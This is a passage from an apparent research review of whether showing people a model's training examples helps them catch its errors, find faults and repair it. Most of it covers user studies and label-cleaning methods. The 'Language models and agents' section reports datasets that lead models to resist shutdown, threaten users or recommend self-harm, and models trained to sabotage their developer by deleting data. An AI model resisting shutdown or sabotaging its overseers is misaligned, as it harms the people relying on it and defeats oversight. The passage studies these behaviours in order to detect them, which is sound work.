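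When the model contradicted a right answer, people with no explanation gave up that answer 11% of the time, compared with 21% for people with neighbours and 27% for people with neighbours and maps. People given these explanations also accepted more of the model's corrections. The rate of keeping right answers and the rate of accepting corrections add up to 1.30 with no explanation and 1.28 with neighbours, so the neighbours made people more willing to follow the model but no better at telling when they should. Both groups became about seven percentage points more accurate.

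Some of these differences are less certain than the table suggests. Casolin and colleagues found significant differences only when they combined the two groups that saw neighbours. The combined group had a higher RAIR than people with maps (99% confidence interval 0.3 to 32.9 points), but they report no significant difference in RAIR from people who saw only suggestions. The combined group had a lower RSR than people who saw only suggestions (95% interval 1.0 to 24.6 points), but not a significantly lower one than people with maps. The differences also appeared only among people whose first answers were at least as accurate as the model's, and even there the evidence was weak.

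In the second part, the same people saw four new photographs with the same kind of explanation as before but without the model's suggestion, which they had to guess. For one photograph, the model was wrong and both neighbours belonged to the species it had chosen. People with neighbours guessed its choice correctly 33.6 points more often than people with maps (margin of error 21.0). For another, the model was right but only one neighbour belonged to the species it had chosen, and people with neighbours did 29.1 points worse than people with maps (margin 23.9). Each result comes from a single photograph, so the peculiarities of one bird could account for much of the difference.

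People may not have needed to understand much about the model to guess its suggestion. Anyone who recognised the species in both neighbours could name it without knowing why the model had chosen it. But the same two pictures also look like evidence that the model is right. In the first part of the experiment, four of the five wrong suggestions came with two neighbours of the suggested species. A person hesitating between two similar species would have seen two birds of the wrong species that resembled the photograph.

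### Misread digits that seem less wrong

Handwritten digits are much easier to judge than birds, but examples can make people judge errors less harshly there too. In *Play MNIST For Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) showed 349 people a neural network's classifications of digits and asked them to rate how correct each was from 1 to 5. Some people saw the digit's three nearest neighbours from the training data, with their labels. Others saw three unrelated labelled digits, so that everyone had the same amount to look at.

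In the first experiment, people rated wrong classifications 1.82 on average when shown nearest neighbours and 1.62 when shown unrelated digits. In the second, the averages were 1.40 and 1.24. Both differences were significant, but neighbours did not reliably change the ratings of right classifications. Ford and colleagues describe the same pattern in an earlier experiment by Kenny, Quinn and Keane, in which six of the 30 classifications were wrong. In all three experiments, neighbours had no significant effect on people's trust in the system as a whole.

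These shifts are small and near the bottom of the scale. People still thought the classifications were wrong, and they did not have to act on them. Ford and colleagues suggest that the neighbours showed the network working consistently from misleading data, as in Keane and Kenny's example of the 6 read as a 0. A developer would find that useful, but it could be more dangerous for an overseer who cannot see the right answer as easily as people can read a digit, because a consistent reason for a wrong answer may be all the overseer has.

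### A price formula in plain view

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, found a similar difference between how well people predict a model and how well they correct it, in a study that used no examples. In four experiments with 3,800 participants, people estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula, a weighted sum of two or eight facts about the flat, while others saw only its estimates. The estimates were the same for nearly every flat, so the groups differed only in how the researchers presented the model.

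People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing the model's estimates. They then priced a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms in only 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and estimated the price at $1.5 million, which the researchers were confident was far too high. People who saw a formula stayed closer to this estimate than people who did not, and those who saw the two-fact formula settled on an average of $1.48 million.

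A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where people priced all the flats themselves before they saw the model, which may have made them look harder at each one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula normally distracts people from a flat's odd features. They tested this in the fourth experiment by adding a warning about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms to some screens. People with the formula again corrected the model less when they saw no warning, but did as well as everyone else when they saw one.

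A bank could easily copy that remedy by flagging unusual applications. But distraction is unlikely to fully explain the bird results. Casolin and colleagues' participants also committed to an answer before seeing the model's suggestion, though they did so one photograph at a time, and those shown neighbours still abandoned more correct answers.

### True labels beside the examples

Six things might determine whether examples help people notice a model's errors or lead people to accept them: the labels shown with the examples, how well the examples match the output, the overseer's expertise, the model's stated confidence, the effort of checking, and feedback on outcomes. Researchers have compared different levels of match, expertise, confidence and effort within single experiments, although the experiments on effort did not use examples. The evidence on labels and feedback comes from comparing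 studies that also differ in other ways.

Chen and colleagues showed people the neighbours' labels, and people rejected more of the model's errors than they did with feature scores. Casolin and colleagues left the labels out, and people rejected fewer errors than they did with no explanation. The labels may explain why the results differed, but the two studies also used different tasks and participants, and only Chen and colleagues asked people to think aloud. To isolate the effect of labels, researchers would have to show everyone the same neighbours and give only half of the participants the labels.

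Labels can't fully solve the problem, because participants in Ford and colleagues' study saw them and still rated errors as more correct. A label of "0" next to a digit that looks like a 6 supports the network's mistake. Labels would also have helped little with most of the wrong bird suggestions, because the neighbours belonged to the suggested species and their labels would have repeated the wrong answer.

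A label is most useful when it shows that the model got a similar case wrong, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Such mistakes may be rare among training cases, because many neural networks fit their training data almost perfectly. A developer could instead retrieve similar cases from labelled data kept out of training, where the model makes errors at roughly its normal rate. The loan officer would then see past applicants whom the network had misclassified, but none of the cases shown would have been used to train it.

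### Examples that match the output

In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) tested how much it matters whether the examples agree with the model. They asked 136 people to identify 12 birds each, before and after seeing the model's prediction, which was right for six birds and wrong for the other six. Of these participants, 67 saw the prediction with the three most similar training images, without labels. The other 69 saw it with a short written description of the bird's features.

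For half of the right predictions and half of the wrong ones, all three images showed the predicted species. For the rest, at least two of the images showed other species. When the prediction was wrong, bird experts kept 29% of their right answers if the images matched it, compared with 57% if they did not. Whether the written descriptions were accurate made no significant difference of this kind.

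Mismatched images also made people reject good advice. When the prediction was right, RAIR was 26 points lower with mismatched images than with matching ones among non-experts (p = .01), and 16 points lower among experts (p = .10). People seem to have taken a match between the images and the prediction as a sign that the prediction was right. Morrison and colleagues made matching images equally common with right and wrong predictions, so a match gave no information about whether the prediction was right. The same habit would help in ordinary use if mismatches are more common with wrong predictions there.

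This is the most direct evidence that good examples can make errors persuasive, but the test did not fully isolate the effect of the examples. The researchers chose matching and mismatched sets from the retrieval method's output, so the two kinds of set came with different birds. If all three of a bird's nearest neighbours belong to the wrong species, the bird may look unusually like that species. An expert might have doubted a right answer because of that resemblance alone.

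A developer who chooses the retrieval method whose examples most often match the predicted class may get one that supports the model's wrong predictions as readily as its right ones. Yet developers tend to treat matching as a good quality. Morrison and colleagues call matching images "correct" even when the prediction is wrong, and Casolin and colleagues call them high-quality.

Expertise protected people only partly. Experts kept more of their right answers than non-experts did, and with the images they got 55% of the birds right, compared with 43% for non-experts and 50% for the model. However, matching images led the experts to abandon many right answers. Only 8% of non-experts' first answers were right, so they had few to abandon, and the experiment can hardly show whether matching images mislead them too. Casolin and colleagues gave everyone reference pictures to avoid this problem,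 and they too found differences in reliance only among the better performers. Neither team could assign expertise at random, so experts may also have differed from other people in confidence or interest.

Misleading explanations may harm people's accuracy even after they stop using the model. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes a later experiment by Spitzer and others in which people classified architectural styles. Incorrect text explanations made them less accurate both while they worked with the AI and when they later worked alone. This result doesn't settle whether misleading examples have the same lasting effect, but the risk is clear for trainees who use a model while learning a job.

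### Confidence and the effort of checking

A model's stated confidence may make a persuasive example more persuasive. In *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions*, Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (2023) compared three styles of explanation for image and text classifications, using cases where the model's certainty varied. Examples, which they call inductive explanations, persuaded people most, even when the model was wrong, and led them to over-rely on the model for both images and texts. People's own uncertainty also affected their decisions, and they were usually overconfident.

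In the same researchers' study of stock trading, *Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations*, examples were again the most persuasive style of explanation when the model was confident but wrong. The problem can also arise when people aren't shown that the model is confident, since Casolin and colleagues showed people only a suggestion and an explanation. Cau (2025) adds that researchers have done little work on how people respond to several pieces of information about an AI at once.

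*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. In its experiments, a simulated AI chose one of four exits from a maze and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit. If the answer was wrong, the path went through a wall.

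The highlighted path made people accept fewer wrong answers in large mazes, which were hard to solve alone, but not in small or medium-sized ones. When the researchers replaced it with a list of steps such as "left, up, right", people accepted more wrong answers than with the highlighted path, and about as many as with no explanation. The 15 people who saw a version in which the path turned blue after crossing a wall accepted no wrong answers. In another experiment with 114 people, raising the bonus for a right answer from one cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

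These experiments varied effort and reward directly, so the evidence on mazes is strong. Applying it to examples requires a further inference, because two pictures of the wrong species don't prove that the answer is wrong, as a path through a wall does. To catch the error, a person has to compare beaks and feathers closely, and perhaps recall another species that is not on the screen. By Vasconcelos and colleagues' reasoning, examples should reduce over-reliance only when they make checking the answer easier than doing the task alone. For a bird, adding the nearest image of the model's second choice might help by letting people compare the two species side by side.

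One of Casolin and colleagues' results fits this account. Their better performers had higher RAIR and RSR on unclear photographs than on clear ones, perhaps because they put more effort into the cases that needed it. But this result is an average over all four groups, so it does not explain why people shown neighbours accepted more errors.

### Feedback on outcomes

People might learn when to distrust convincing examples if they were told the right answer after each decision. Casolin and colleagues didn't tell participants how accurate they were until the end, so participants couldn't learn along the way that two matching neighbours did not reliably mean a correct answer.

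In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 74 earlier studies to look for an effect of such feedback. For each result, they compared the person and AI together with whichever did better alone. When people had explanations but no feedback, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse (95% interval 0.11 to 0.48). When people had both, it did 0.30 better, although the interval ran from 0.18 worse to 0.48 better. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

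Only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback in any condition, and none of the ten compared people who received it with people who did not. Studies with feedback may therefore have had better results for some other reason, such as easier tasks. Berger and colleagues also grouped all kinds of explanation together, so their analysis does not show whether feedback makes people more careful with examples in particular.

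A little practice with feedback does not seem to be enough to stop people from accepting errors. In the first flat-price experiment, people saw the true prices of ten flats during training but still overvalued the three-bathroom flat. Practice with feedback did not make examples useful in Cau and Spano's loan experiment either. People may need to see the kind of error they will later have to catch, and a short practice round may not include it.

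Loan officers would struggle to get such feedback from their own decisions. An officer may wait two years to learn whether a borrower has fallen behind, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan. If the network wrongly outputs "Bad" for applicant 1272 and the officer agrees because of five similar past cases, the bank will never find out about the mistake.

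## Noticing that a model is faulty

If the network is wrong about applicant 1272, the mistake may be a one-off. Some borrowers with poor records find better jobs and repay, and no model could predict that from a credit report. A fault is a cause that keeps producing errors until someone removes it. For example, some records, like the past case with a risk score of 0, have missing data. If the network learned from them that a score of 0 means "Bad", it would output "Bad" for good applicants whose scores were missing. An officer who overruled one of these outputs would help one applicant, but the fault would remain.

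That fault would be a spurious correlation. Mislabelled training data, such as the 6s labelled 0, can also cause a fault. A language model can pick up an unwanted behavior, such as lying, from training data that seem unrelated to it.

### Faults behind correct outputs

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) deliberately created a faulty model in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* by pasting every bird in a training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The resulting classifier got 97% right on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals, so it had learned to use the background. It also got 97% right on new pictures of animals on the expected backgrounds, while a classifier trained and tested on ordinary pictures got 94%. Anyone who compared these last two scores would have preferred the faulty model. Its fault would show only when an animal appeared on an unexpected background,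 such as a dog against a blue sky.

Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, describe such models as "right for the wrong reasons". They created a less obvious example by deleting every negative review that contained the word "movie" from a set of film reviews. A model trained on the rest correctly classified only 47.5% of the test reviews containing that word, no better than guessing. But the word appears in fewer than 3.3% of reviews, so the fault could lower the model's overall accuracy by less than two percentage points. An overseer who read 20 random reviews would have less than an even chance of seeing the word, and if it appeared in a positive review, the model would probably classify that review correctly anyway.

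### Testers who went by the predictions

Adebayo and colleagues recruited 54 people through a university mailing list to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. More than 80% had some experience with machine learning. The testers saw photographs of four breeds at a time, with the model's predictions and maps of the important regions. They then rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

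The study compared one sound model with four faulty conditions. In three of these, the researchers replaced the model's final layer with random numbers, trained the model on random labels, or tried the sound model on breeds it had never learned. Testers rejected the model in all three, mainly because they could see that it had named the wrong breeds. They rarely gave the maps as their reason.

The fourth faulty model had learned to recognise breeds by their backgrounds, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees. Testers saw its predictions only for photographs with those backgrounds, so the predictions showed little sign of the fault. Its median rating was 2 with two kinds of map and 3 with a third, while the sound model's was 4 with the first two and 3 with the third. With each kind of map, most testers said the map did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, but some still recommended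 the model.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people failed to identify defective models from the maps. That seems slightly harsh, since ratings dropped clearly with two of the three maps. But every tester saw maps, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop the maps caused. The photographs themselves may have made people suspicious, because a Newfoundland on sand dunes looks odd whatever the map highlights.

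The researchers tested training examples only in a small experiment without participants. They used influence functions to rank the training images for each of 50 pictures with the spurious background. On average, 91% of the 86 top-ranked images (the top 1%) also had that background. A developer who looked through them would almost certainly notice it, but the figure is difficult to interpret because the researchers do not report what share of all the training images had the background. If the share was around 90%, a random selection would have looked the same.

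The maps were of little use for finding mislabelled data. The map for a training picture looked much the same whether the model had learned that picture with the right label or the wrong one. Ranking the training pictures by self-influence, which measures how strongly each picture affects the model's error on that picture, looked more promising. In a test on 50 pictures, a developer would have had to check an average of 11% of the training set, or about 950 pictures, to find mislabelled ones.

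### Confirming a suspected fault and finding an unsuspected one

All 50 pictures in the background test had the spurious background, so the researchers were checking for a fault they knew about. The later paper *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) covers the case where the overseer doesn't know what to look for. It describes an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. Unknown to her, the model relies on a tag that one hospital prints on its images. If she suspects the tag, she can choose an X-ray that has one and see whether the most influential training images have it too. If she doesn't, she may well choose X-rays without tags, and the most influential training images for those may look normal.

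The researchers trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. To make some of them faulty, they added a tag, a stripe or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They then measured how strongly each model relied on the added signal:

S = P(f(x + s) = j | f(x) ≠ j)

Here x is an image without the signal, s is the signal, f gives the model's output and j is the class that carried the signal in training. S is the probability that adding the signal switches the output to j. A model counted as faulty if S was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and as sound if S was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

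When the model was faulty, more of the top-ranked training examples for images with the signal also carried the signal. For images without it, a statistical test could not distinguish the faulty model's examples from the sound model's. The test measured only how often the examples belonged to the image's true class, so it could have missed other differences. This measure could also mislead a developer, because more of the top examples belonged to the true class in the faulty models, which would normally suggest that the explanations were good.

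The study then gave 200 people the tester's task. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Only some of the 200 learned in advance that the model might rely on a spurious signal. Participants saw the model's predictions with a feature map, a concept-based explanation, the most influential training examples or no explanation. The concept-based method measures how much an output depends on an idea the user defines, such as "stripes". The table shows the median ratings.

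| | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Feature map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who saw training examples gave every model a 3. Without a warning, they rated the faulty model lower than people who saw only predictions did, but they rated the sound model lower by just as much. The examples seem to have made people more doubtful about models in general, without helping them tell which one was faulty. Only people who had both the warning and the concept-based explanation rejected the faulty model, and only when they could see the signal.

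This is the most direct evidence on whether training examples help people notice a fault, and it is discouraging. But it comes from a single experiment with dog photographs, and medians on a five-point scale can hide moderate differences. Adebayo and colleagues calculated influence on a simpler model trained to imitate the network. The imitation was close (a correlation of 0.87), but examples taken from the network itself might have been more revealing.

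Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied to this study in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, asking whether the explanations contain information that people overlook. They replaced the human tester with a classifier that predicted from an explanation whether the model was faulty or sound. For each type of fault, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models on simple computer-drawn shapes, and kept 30 of each for the final test. Given influential examples, the classifier was right 89% of the time when the spurious signal was a small square, 88% for a stripe and 80% for noise. Given feature maps, the corresponding figures were 80%, 83% and 72%.

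The examples were informative even for shapes that lacked the signal and belonged to an unaffected class. For those shapes, the classifier was right 86% of the time from the examples with the square, compared with 59% from maps. So the examples for an ordinary input may still reveal the fault, at least to a program.

However, this classifier was trained on explanations of 140 models, labeled by whether each model had that same fault. It could therefore learn how the signal changes the examples without a description of the signal. The engineer with the knee X-rays has only one model and no labeled explanations to learn from. Cardozo and colleagues accept that people often cannot perceive this information, and they did not test any people.

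Overseers most need help finding faults, because once they suspect one, they can often test for it more directly. The engineer can add the hospital's tag to an X-ray that doesn't have one and see whether the output changes, which is how the researchers confirmed that their own models were faulty. Training examples would help if they gave her the idea of testing the tag. Idahl and colleagues point out that most experiments on debugging show participants only cases that contain the fault. Such experiments measure how well people recognise a fault once someone has found the right cases for them, and probably overstate how often people would find it themselves.

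### Doctors and a heartbeat classifier

In *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, Suresh, Lewis and colleagues (2022) studied people who knew the subject, using a model with a weakness that nobody had planted. The model sorted single heartbeats from an electrocardiogram into normal beats and three irregular types. It classified 98.3% of test beats correctly, but 89% of the beats in the data were normal. The two rarest types made up 2.7% and 0.8%, and the model classified only 70% of each correctly.

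Eleven physicians and three medical students judged beats with three different displays while thinking aloud. One display highlighted the important parts of the beat with LIME. Another showed the 50 nearest neighbours from the training data, with a chart of their labels and an overlay of their waveforms. These two came in random order. The third always came last and added an editor for stretching, compressing, amplifying or dampening the beat to see how the neighbours changed. Each display came with 12 beats, four of which the model got wrong. The table shows how often people agreed with the model.

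| Prediction | Feature scores | Neighbours | Neighbours and editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| Wrong | 73% | 48% | 50% |

When shown feature scores, people agreed with wrong predictions slightly more often than with right ones. Seven of the 14 leaned towards the right answer and then persuaded themselves to abandon it. One began to call a beat abnormal, saw that the model had classed it as normal, and found reasons to agree. When shown neighbours, people were less likely to accept a wrong prediction, although they often asked for more information instead of rejecting it outright. In a hospital, a doctor could get that information by ordering another test.

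These percentages come from only 14 people and four wrong predictions per display. Nobody saw the predictions without an explanation, so the difference may be partly due to the feature scores hurting people's judgement, as well as the neighbours helping it. The neighbour display also gave people more information than the two unlabelled birds in Casolin and colleagues' experiment. It showed 50 labelled neighbours, so people could see at once when similar training examples had different labels.

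The neighbours made people question the model and the labels as well as the single prediction. Everyone relied less on the model when the neighbours' waveforms varied widely, and some could tell natural variation from a sign that the model was unreliable. Several questioned the labels. One asked why beats that looked abnormal were labelled "normal". Another, a medical student, guessed from the examples that the people who labelled the data had used information that the model lacked. The student had found a real limitation of the model, because the labellers had also seen the beats before and after each one.

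None of the participants thought of the possibility that the data contained too few examples of the rare types of beat. When a rare beat has few close relatives in the training data, the list of 50 neighbours fills up with poor matches, which participants noticed and found confusing. When they used the editor to change a beat in a way that should have made it look more like one of the irregular types, the neighbours sometimes became more normal instead. Participants then sensibly relied less on the model, but they still couldn't say what was wrong with it. After the session, Suresh and colleagues explained the shortage, and the participants understood it easily.

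A table of how many beats of each type the dataset contains would have shown the shortage better than any number of neighbours, because even fifty neighbours show only the training data near one beat. Suresh and colleagues recommend giving users this kind of information about the whole dataset at the start. The editor mostly helped people confirm ideas they already had. Ten participants used it to test a specific prediction about the model, but others, especially the students, often couldn't think of anything to test.

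### Language models and agents

A doctor can see a heartbeat, its predicted type and its neighbors on one screen, and can question the neighbors' labels. But the training data behind a language model's fault may not contain a single example of the bad behavior. A dataset meant to teach business skills to Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, made it more dishonest. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes this case and presents a system that searches for more such datasets.

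The researchers' search produced 6,575 datasets, each with about 150 prompts and responses. Training a model on one of them causes at least one of eight behaviors, such as resisting shutdown, threatening the user or recommending self-harm. For example, a small model trained on everyday questions and answers with no sign of distress responded to criticism with repeated apologies. Of all the datasets, 72% had their intended side effect on all five of the other models the researchers tried. The causes therefore lie largely in the data, so a careful reader might hope to find them there.

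Ye and colleagues tested whether people could tell from training data which behavior it would cause in a model. They recruited 25 machine learning researchers and dropped four who failed an attention check. The other 21 were each given eight datasets and guessed which of eight behaviors each dataset caused. They saw ten training examples from each and could open all 150, which they did about a third of the time. In 63% of their guesses, they named a behavior that the dataset did cause. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because most of the datasets caused several of the behaviors. If only the intended behavior counts, they scored 21%, compared with 12.5% by chance.

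GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored 86% on the same datasets, or 57% if only the intended behavior counted as correct. Much of the difference came from answering "resisting shutdown", which was true of two thirds of the datasets. Even the stricter score is far above the researchers' 21%. Claude Opus 4.8 worked without the list of behaviors but could make four guesses about each dataset. For 19% of the whole collection, none of its guesses matched the intended behavior. A language model that reads the training data may therefore be better than a person at suggesting which faults to test for.

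The search favoured datasets with effects that are hard to predict, so the human result doesn't measure how well experts can read training data in general. In other ways the task was easier than an overseer's. Participants had only 150 examples to consider, and they knew that each dataset caused at least one of eight listed behaviors, while a developer with a new model has no list. But participants never saw the model's outputs. A developer who had already noticed the repeated apologies could use training data attribution to look for the examples most responsible, and might find a pattern that someone reading the whole dataset without that clue would miss.

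Ye and colleagues studied only behavior that appears in a single response. An agent, which takes many actions to complete a task, may misbehave in ways that no single response reveals. To test its own audits, Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data or making code changes that break things. These models generally did so only when used inside Anthropic. Deleting a file is often a normal part of a job, so to tell whether a deletion is sabotage, an overseer has to know what the task was, what the agent did before and whether it acts the same way elsewhere.

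Training examples are awkward to use on a record of an agent's actions, because someone must first decide which part to explain. The examples that most influenced a command to delete a file may be ordinary instructions for deleting files. They would explain how the agent knew the command, but not why it deleted data the company needed. Explaining the whole sequence avoids this problem, but each training example is then likely to account for even less of the result.

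None of these studies compares people who see the training examples behind a language model's misbehavior with people who see another explanation or none. Ye and colleagues' datasets would be a good starting point for such an experiment because their side effects are already known. Researchers could mix one of the datasets into a larger set of ordinary training data and show all participants the same worrying outputs. One group would also see the most influential training examples, and another would see examples chosen at random. Both groups would then predict what else the model was likely to do. A third of the models should have no fault.

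## Correcting a model through its training examples

Suppose the bank confirms that its network treats missing risk scores, recorded as 0, as a sign of a bad borrower. From feature scores, the developers would learn that the risk score drove the outputs, but not what to change. They could drop the feature or limit its weight, but either change might make the network worse for applicants whose scores are correct. The training records with a score of 0 are easier to act on. Developers can fill in the missing values or delete the records, retrain the network, and check whether the fault is gone.

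Several experiments show that such repairs can work. In most of them, a program made the corrections, so they reveal little about whether people can use examples to repair a model.

### Relabelling spam

Koh and Liang tested a simple version on 4,147 emails labelled as spam or ordinary mail. They flipped the labels of a random 10%, about 415 emails, then followed these steps:

1. Train a classifier on all the emails, including the mislabelled ones.
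2. Rank the emails by self-influence, or how strongly each one affects the error on itself.
3. Work down the ranking and restore the label of any email that had been flipped.
4. Retrain the classifier and measure its accuracy on 1,035 other emails.

A mislabelled email tends to rank high because few other emails support its label. Koh and Liang repeated the test 40 times with different flipped labels. For the same amount of checking, going through emails in this order found more errors than checking them at random or starting with those the classifier fitted worst. Someone who checked a random fifth of the emails would expect to find a fifth of the errors, about 83.

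The reviewer was a simulation that knew which labels were wrong, so it never missed an error or changed a correct label. People might come close with spam, because they can tell whether an email is spam by reading it. But a credit report doesn't show whether the borrower later repaid, so a bank's reviewer would have to look up the payment history. Random errors are also relatively easy to find. If one employee had mislabelled every email of a certain type, those emails would support each other's labels, and each would probably rank lower.

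Some faults involve no wrong labels. Koh and Liang trained another model to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The original data included 24 children under ten, of whom three had returned. The researchers removed 20 of the children who had not, so three of the remaining four had returned, and the model then misclassified many children in the test data. The cause was not obvious from the model's weights, because 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one marking a patient as a child. Koh and Liang then ranked the training cases by their influence on one child's wrong prediction, and found that the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next cases. All four records were correct, so a developer would need to add more children to the data rather than relabel anyone.

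### Asking a person about pairs of cases

CINCER, a method that Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations*, designed for data that arrive one case at a time, gives a person two labels to check. It first measures how strongly the model disagrees with a new case's label:

μ = P(ŷ | x) − P(ỹ | x)

Here x is the new case, ŷ is the class the model predicts, ỹ is the label the case came with, and P is the probability the model gives to each. If a loan record comes labelled "Good" and the model gives "Bad" a probability of 0.7 and "Good" 0.3, then μ is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Teso and colleagues treated any case with μ above 0.2 as suspicious.

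For a suspicious case, CINCER finds a counter-example, a highly influential training case that carries the label the model predicted. For the loan record, this would be an earlier borrower labelled "Bad" whose record did much to make the network predict "Bad" instead of the new label. The person then checks both labels and can correct either or both. If the earlier borrower had repaid, the mistake was in the old data, and a system that checked only new labels would have missed it.

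Teso and colleagues tested CINCER on five datasets in which they had corrupted 20% of the training labels. It found about 75% of the mislabelled cases, compared with about 50% for the alternatives, with a similar number of queries. Only about 5% of its queries involved two correct labels. Choosing the nearest neighbour as the counter-example always produced a less accurate model, even on census records, where it led to as many corrected labels as CINCER did. This suggests that correcting an influential case improves the model more.

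The paper reports no human participants, so the corrections presumably came from the stored original labels. A real reviewer might do worse, because the counter-example is chosen to support the model's suspicion. Bird experts in Morrison and colleagues' study abandoned many correct answers when similar images supported the model's wrong prediction. A reviewer persuaded in the same way would add an error to the training data, which could also affect later outputs.

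*Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) describes CINCER as complementary to HILDIF, which changes how much an existing example counts without changing its label. In *HILDIF*, Zylberajch, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) tried to repair a language model used to classify whether one sentence follows from another. The model almost always answered yes when the second sentence reused words from the first, so it would wrongly accept that "the cat chased the dog" follows from "the dog chased the cat".

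In the main test, the researchers picked five sentence pairs that showed the problem and found the 20 most influential training examples for each. An expert rated each example from 1 to 5 for its similarity to the pair, where "similar" meant that both invited the same shortcut. A program then made ten reworded copies of each example per rating point, and the researchers trained the model on the copies. The table shows the model's accuracy on three kinds of misleading pair where the right answer was no.

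| | Same words reordered | Run of words copied | Whole phrase or clause copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 1.0% | 1.3% | 5.7% |
| Repair without ratings | 3.8% | 4.0% | 32.3% |
| Repair with ratings | 20.8% | 18.8% | 41.6% |

Repair made the model slightly worse on pairs where the right answer was yes. With both kinds of pair weighted equally, its accuracy rose from about 51% to 61% after repair using ratings, where guessing would score 50%. An earlier method, *FastIF*, trained the model further on influential examples without human feedback and reported a 2.5% improvement on the same benchmark.

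The ratings came from a single expert, so they don't show what an ordinary overseer could do. The ratings also changed the amount of training. Without them, every example got 50 copies, whereas an example the expert rated 1 got only ten. Some of the benefit may have come from making fewer copies. To check this, Zylberajch and colleagues could have shuffled the expert's ratings among the examples.

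When the researchers chose the starting pairs at random, the expert's ratings made little difference. Many of the influential examples were then hard to compare because they showed either several shortcuts or none. The expert could help the model mainly when the researchers already knew what was wrong with it, and overseers often don't know that.

### Healthcare workers who edited the data

In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) had far more people repair a model. Their 70 participants were healthcare workers with experience of diabetes care, the same group whose results Kenny and colleagues' language models reproduced poorly. The model predicted diabetes from eight facts about each patient and was right about 80% of test cases. Its training data came from 768 women and had obvious problems, including suspiciously many zeros.

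Each participant saw one of three dashboards. The first showed the distribution of each measurement in the training data, warnings about extreme values and a rating of the data's overall quality. The second showed feature-based explanations of the model and a list of rules that approximated its predictions. The third combined the two. Participants had 15 minutes to make the model as accurate as possible. They could remove a measurement, exclude patients whose values fell outside a chosen range, or have the program correct problems such as outliers. The model retrained after each change.

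| | Data dashboard | Model dashboard | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 | 27 | 18 |
| People who improved the model | 59% | 40% | 89% |
| Manual changes that beat the original model | 64% | 46% | 75% |
| Automatic corrections that beat it | 43% | 34% | 59% |

People with the combined dashboard ended with significantly more accurate models than people with only the data dashboard (p = .004) or only the model dashboard (p = .001). The other two groups did not differ significantly. The combined dashboard made the task feel harder, but the three groups did not differ significantly in how well they understood the system or how much they trusted it.

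The reported figures seem to contain a mistake. The paper reports that 59.25% of people improved the model with the data dashboard and 40% with the model dashboard, but these percentages correspond to 16 out of 27 and 10 out of 25. Either the percentages or the group sizes are probably swapped. This doesn't affect the result for the combined dashboard, with which 16 out of 18 people (89%) improved the model.

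A larger concern is that participants could see the test accuracy after every change and keep their best attempt. Some changes will raise the score on a fixed set of test cases by luck, so people who tried more changes, or chose them more cleverly, may have ended with a model that was no better for new patients. Testing the final models on patients whose data had not been used in the exercise would have shown whether this happened. The study also had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much any of the dashboards helped.

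Bhattacharya and colleagues also excluded 22 of the 92 people they recruited for not answering every question or not finishing the task. If the three groups started out about equal in size, the combined group lost the most people, and those who remained may have been unusually persistent.

The dashboards summarised the whole dataset and did not show individual patients. The results therefore support giving overseers information about the training data, but they don't show that seeing individual training cases would help. In interviews with another 30 healthcare workers, 11 wanted explanations of individual cases in addition to the summaries. One interviewee noticed the zeros and suspected a problem in the system rather than in the patients, and this kind of observation could lead to a repair.

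Most interviewees who saw only the model dashboard worried that their changes would make the predictions worse, and some people suggested that colleagues approve changes first. That seems sensible, because small edits can have large effects. In Koh and Liang's dog and fish experiment, an invisible change to one of the 1,800 training images was enough to reverse the classifier's correct answer for 335 of 591 test images.

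### Deleting and rewriting a language model's examples

A person could not check all the data used to train a language model, so researchers have mostly automated both the search and the correction. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) look for the training examples behind a trait, such as "evil", instead of those behind a single answer. They find a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to the trait, then replace the test-case loss in the influence formula with the model's activation along that direction.

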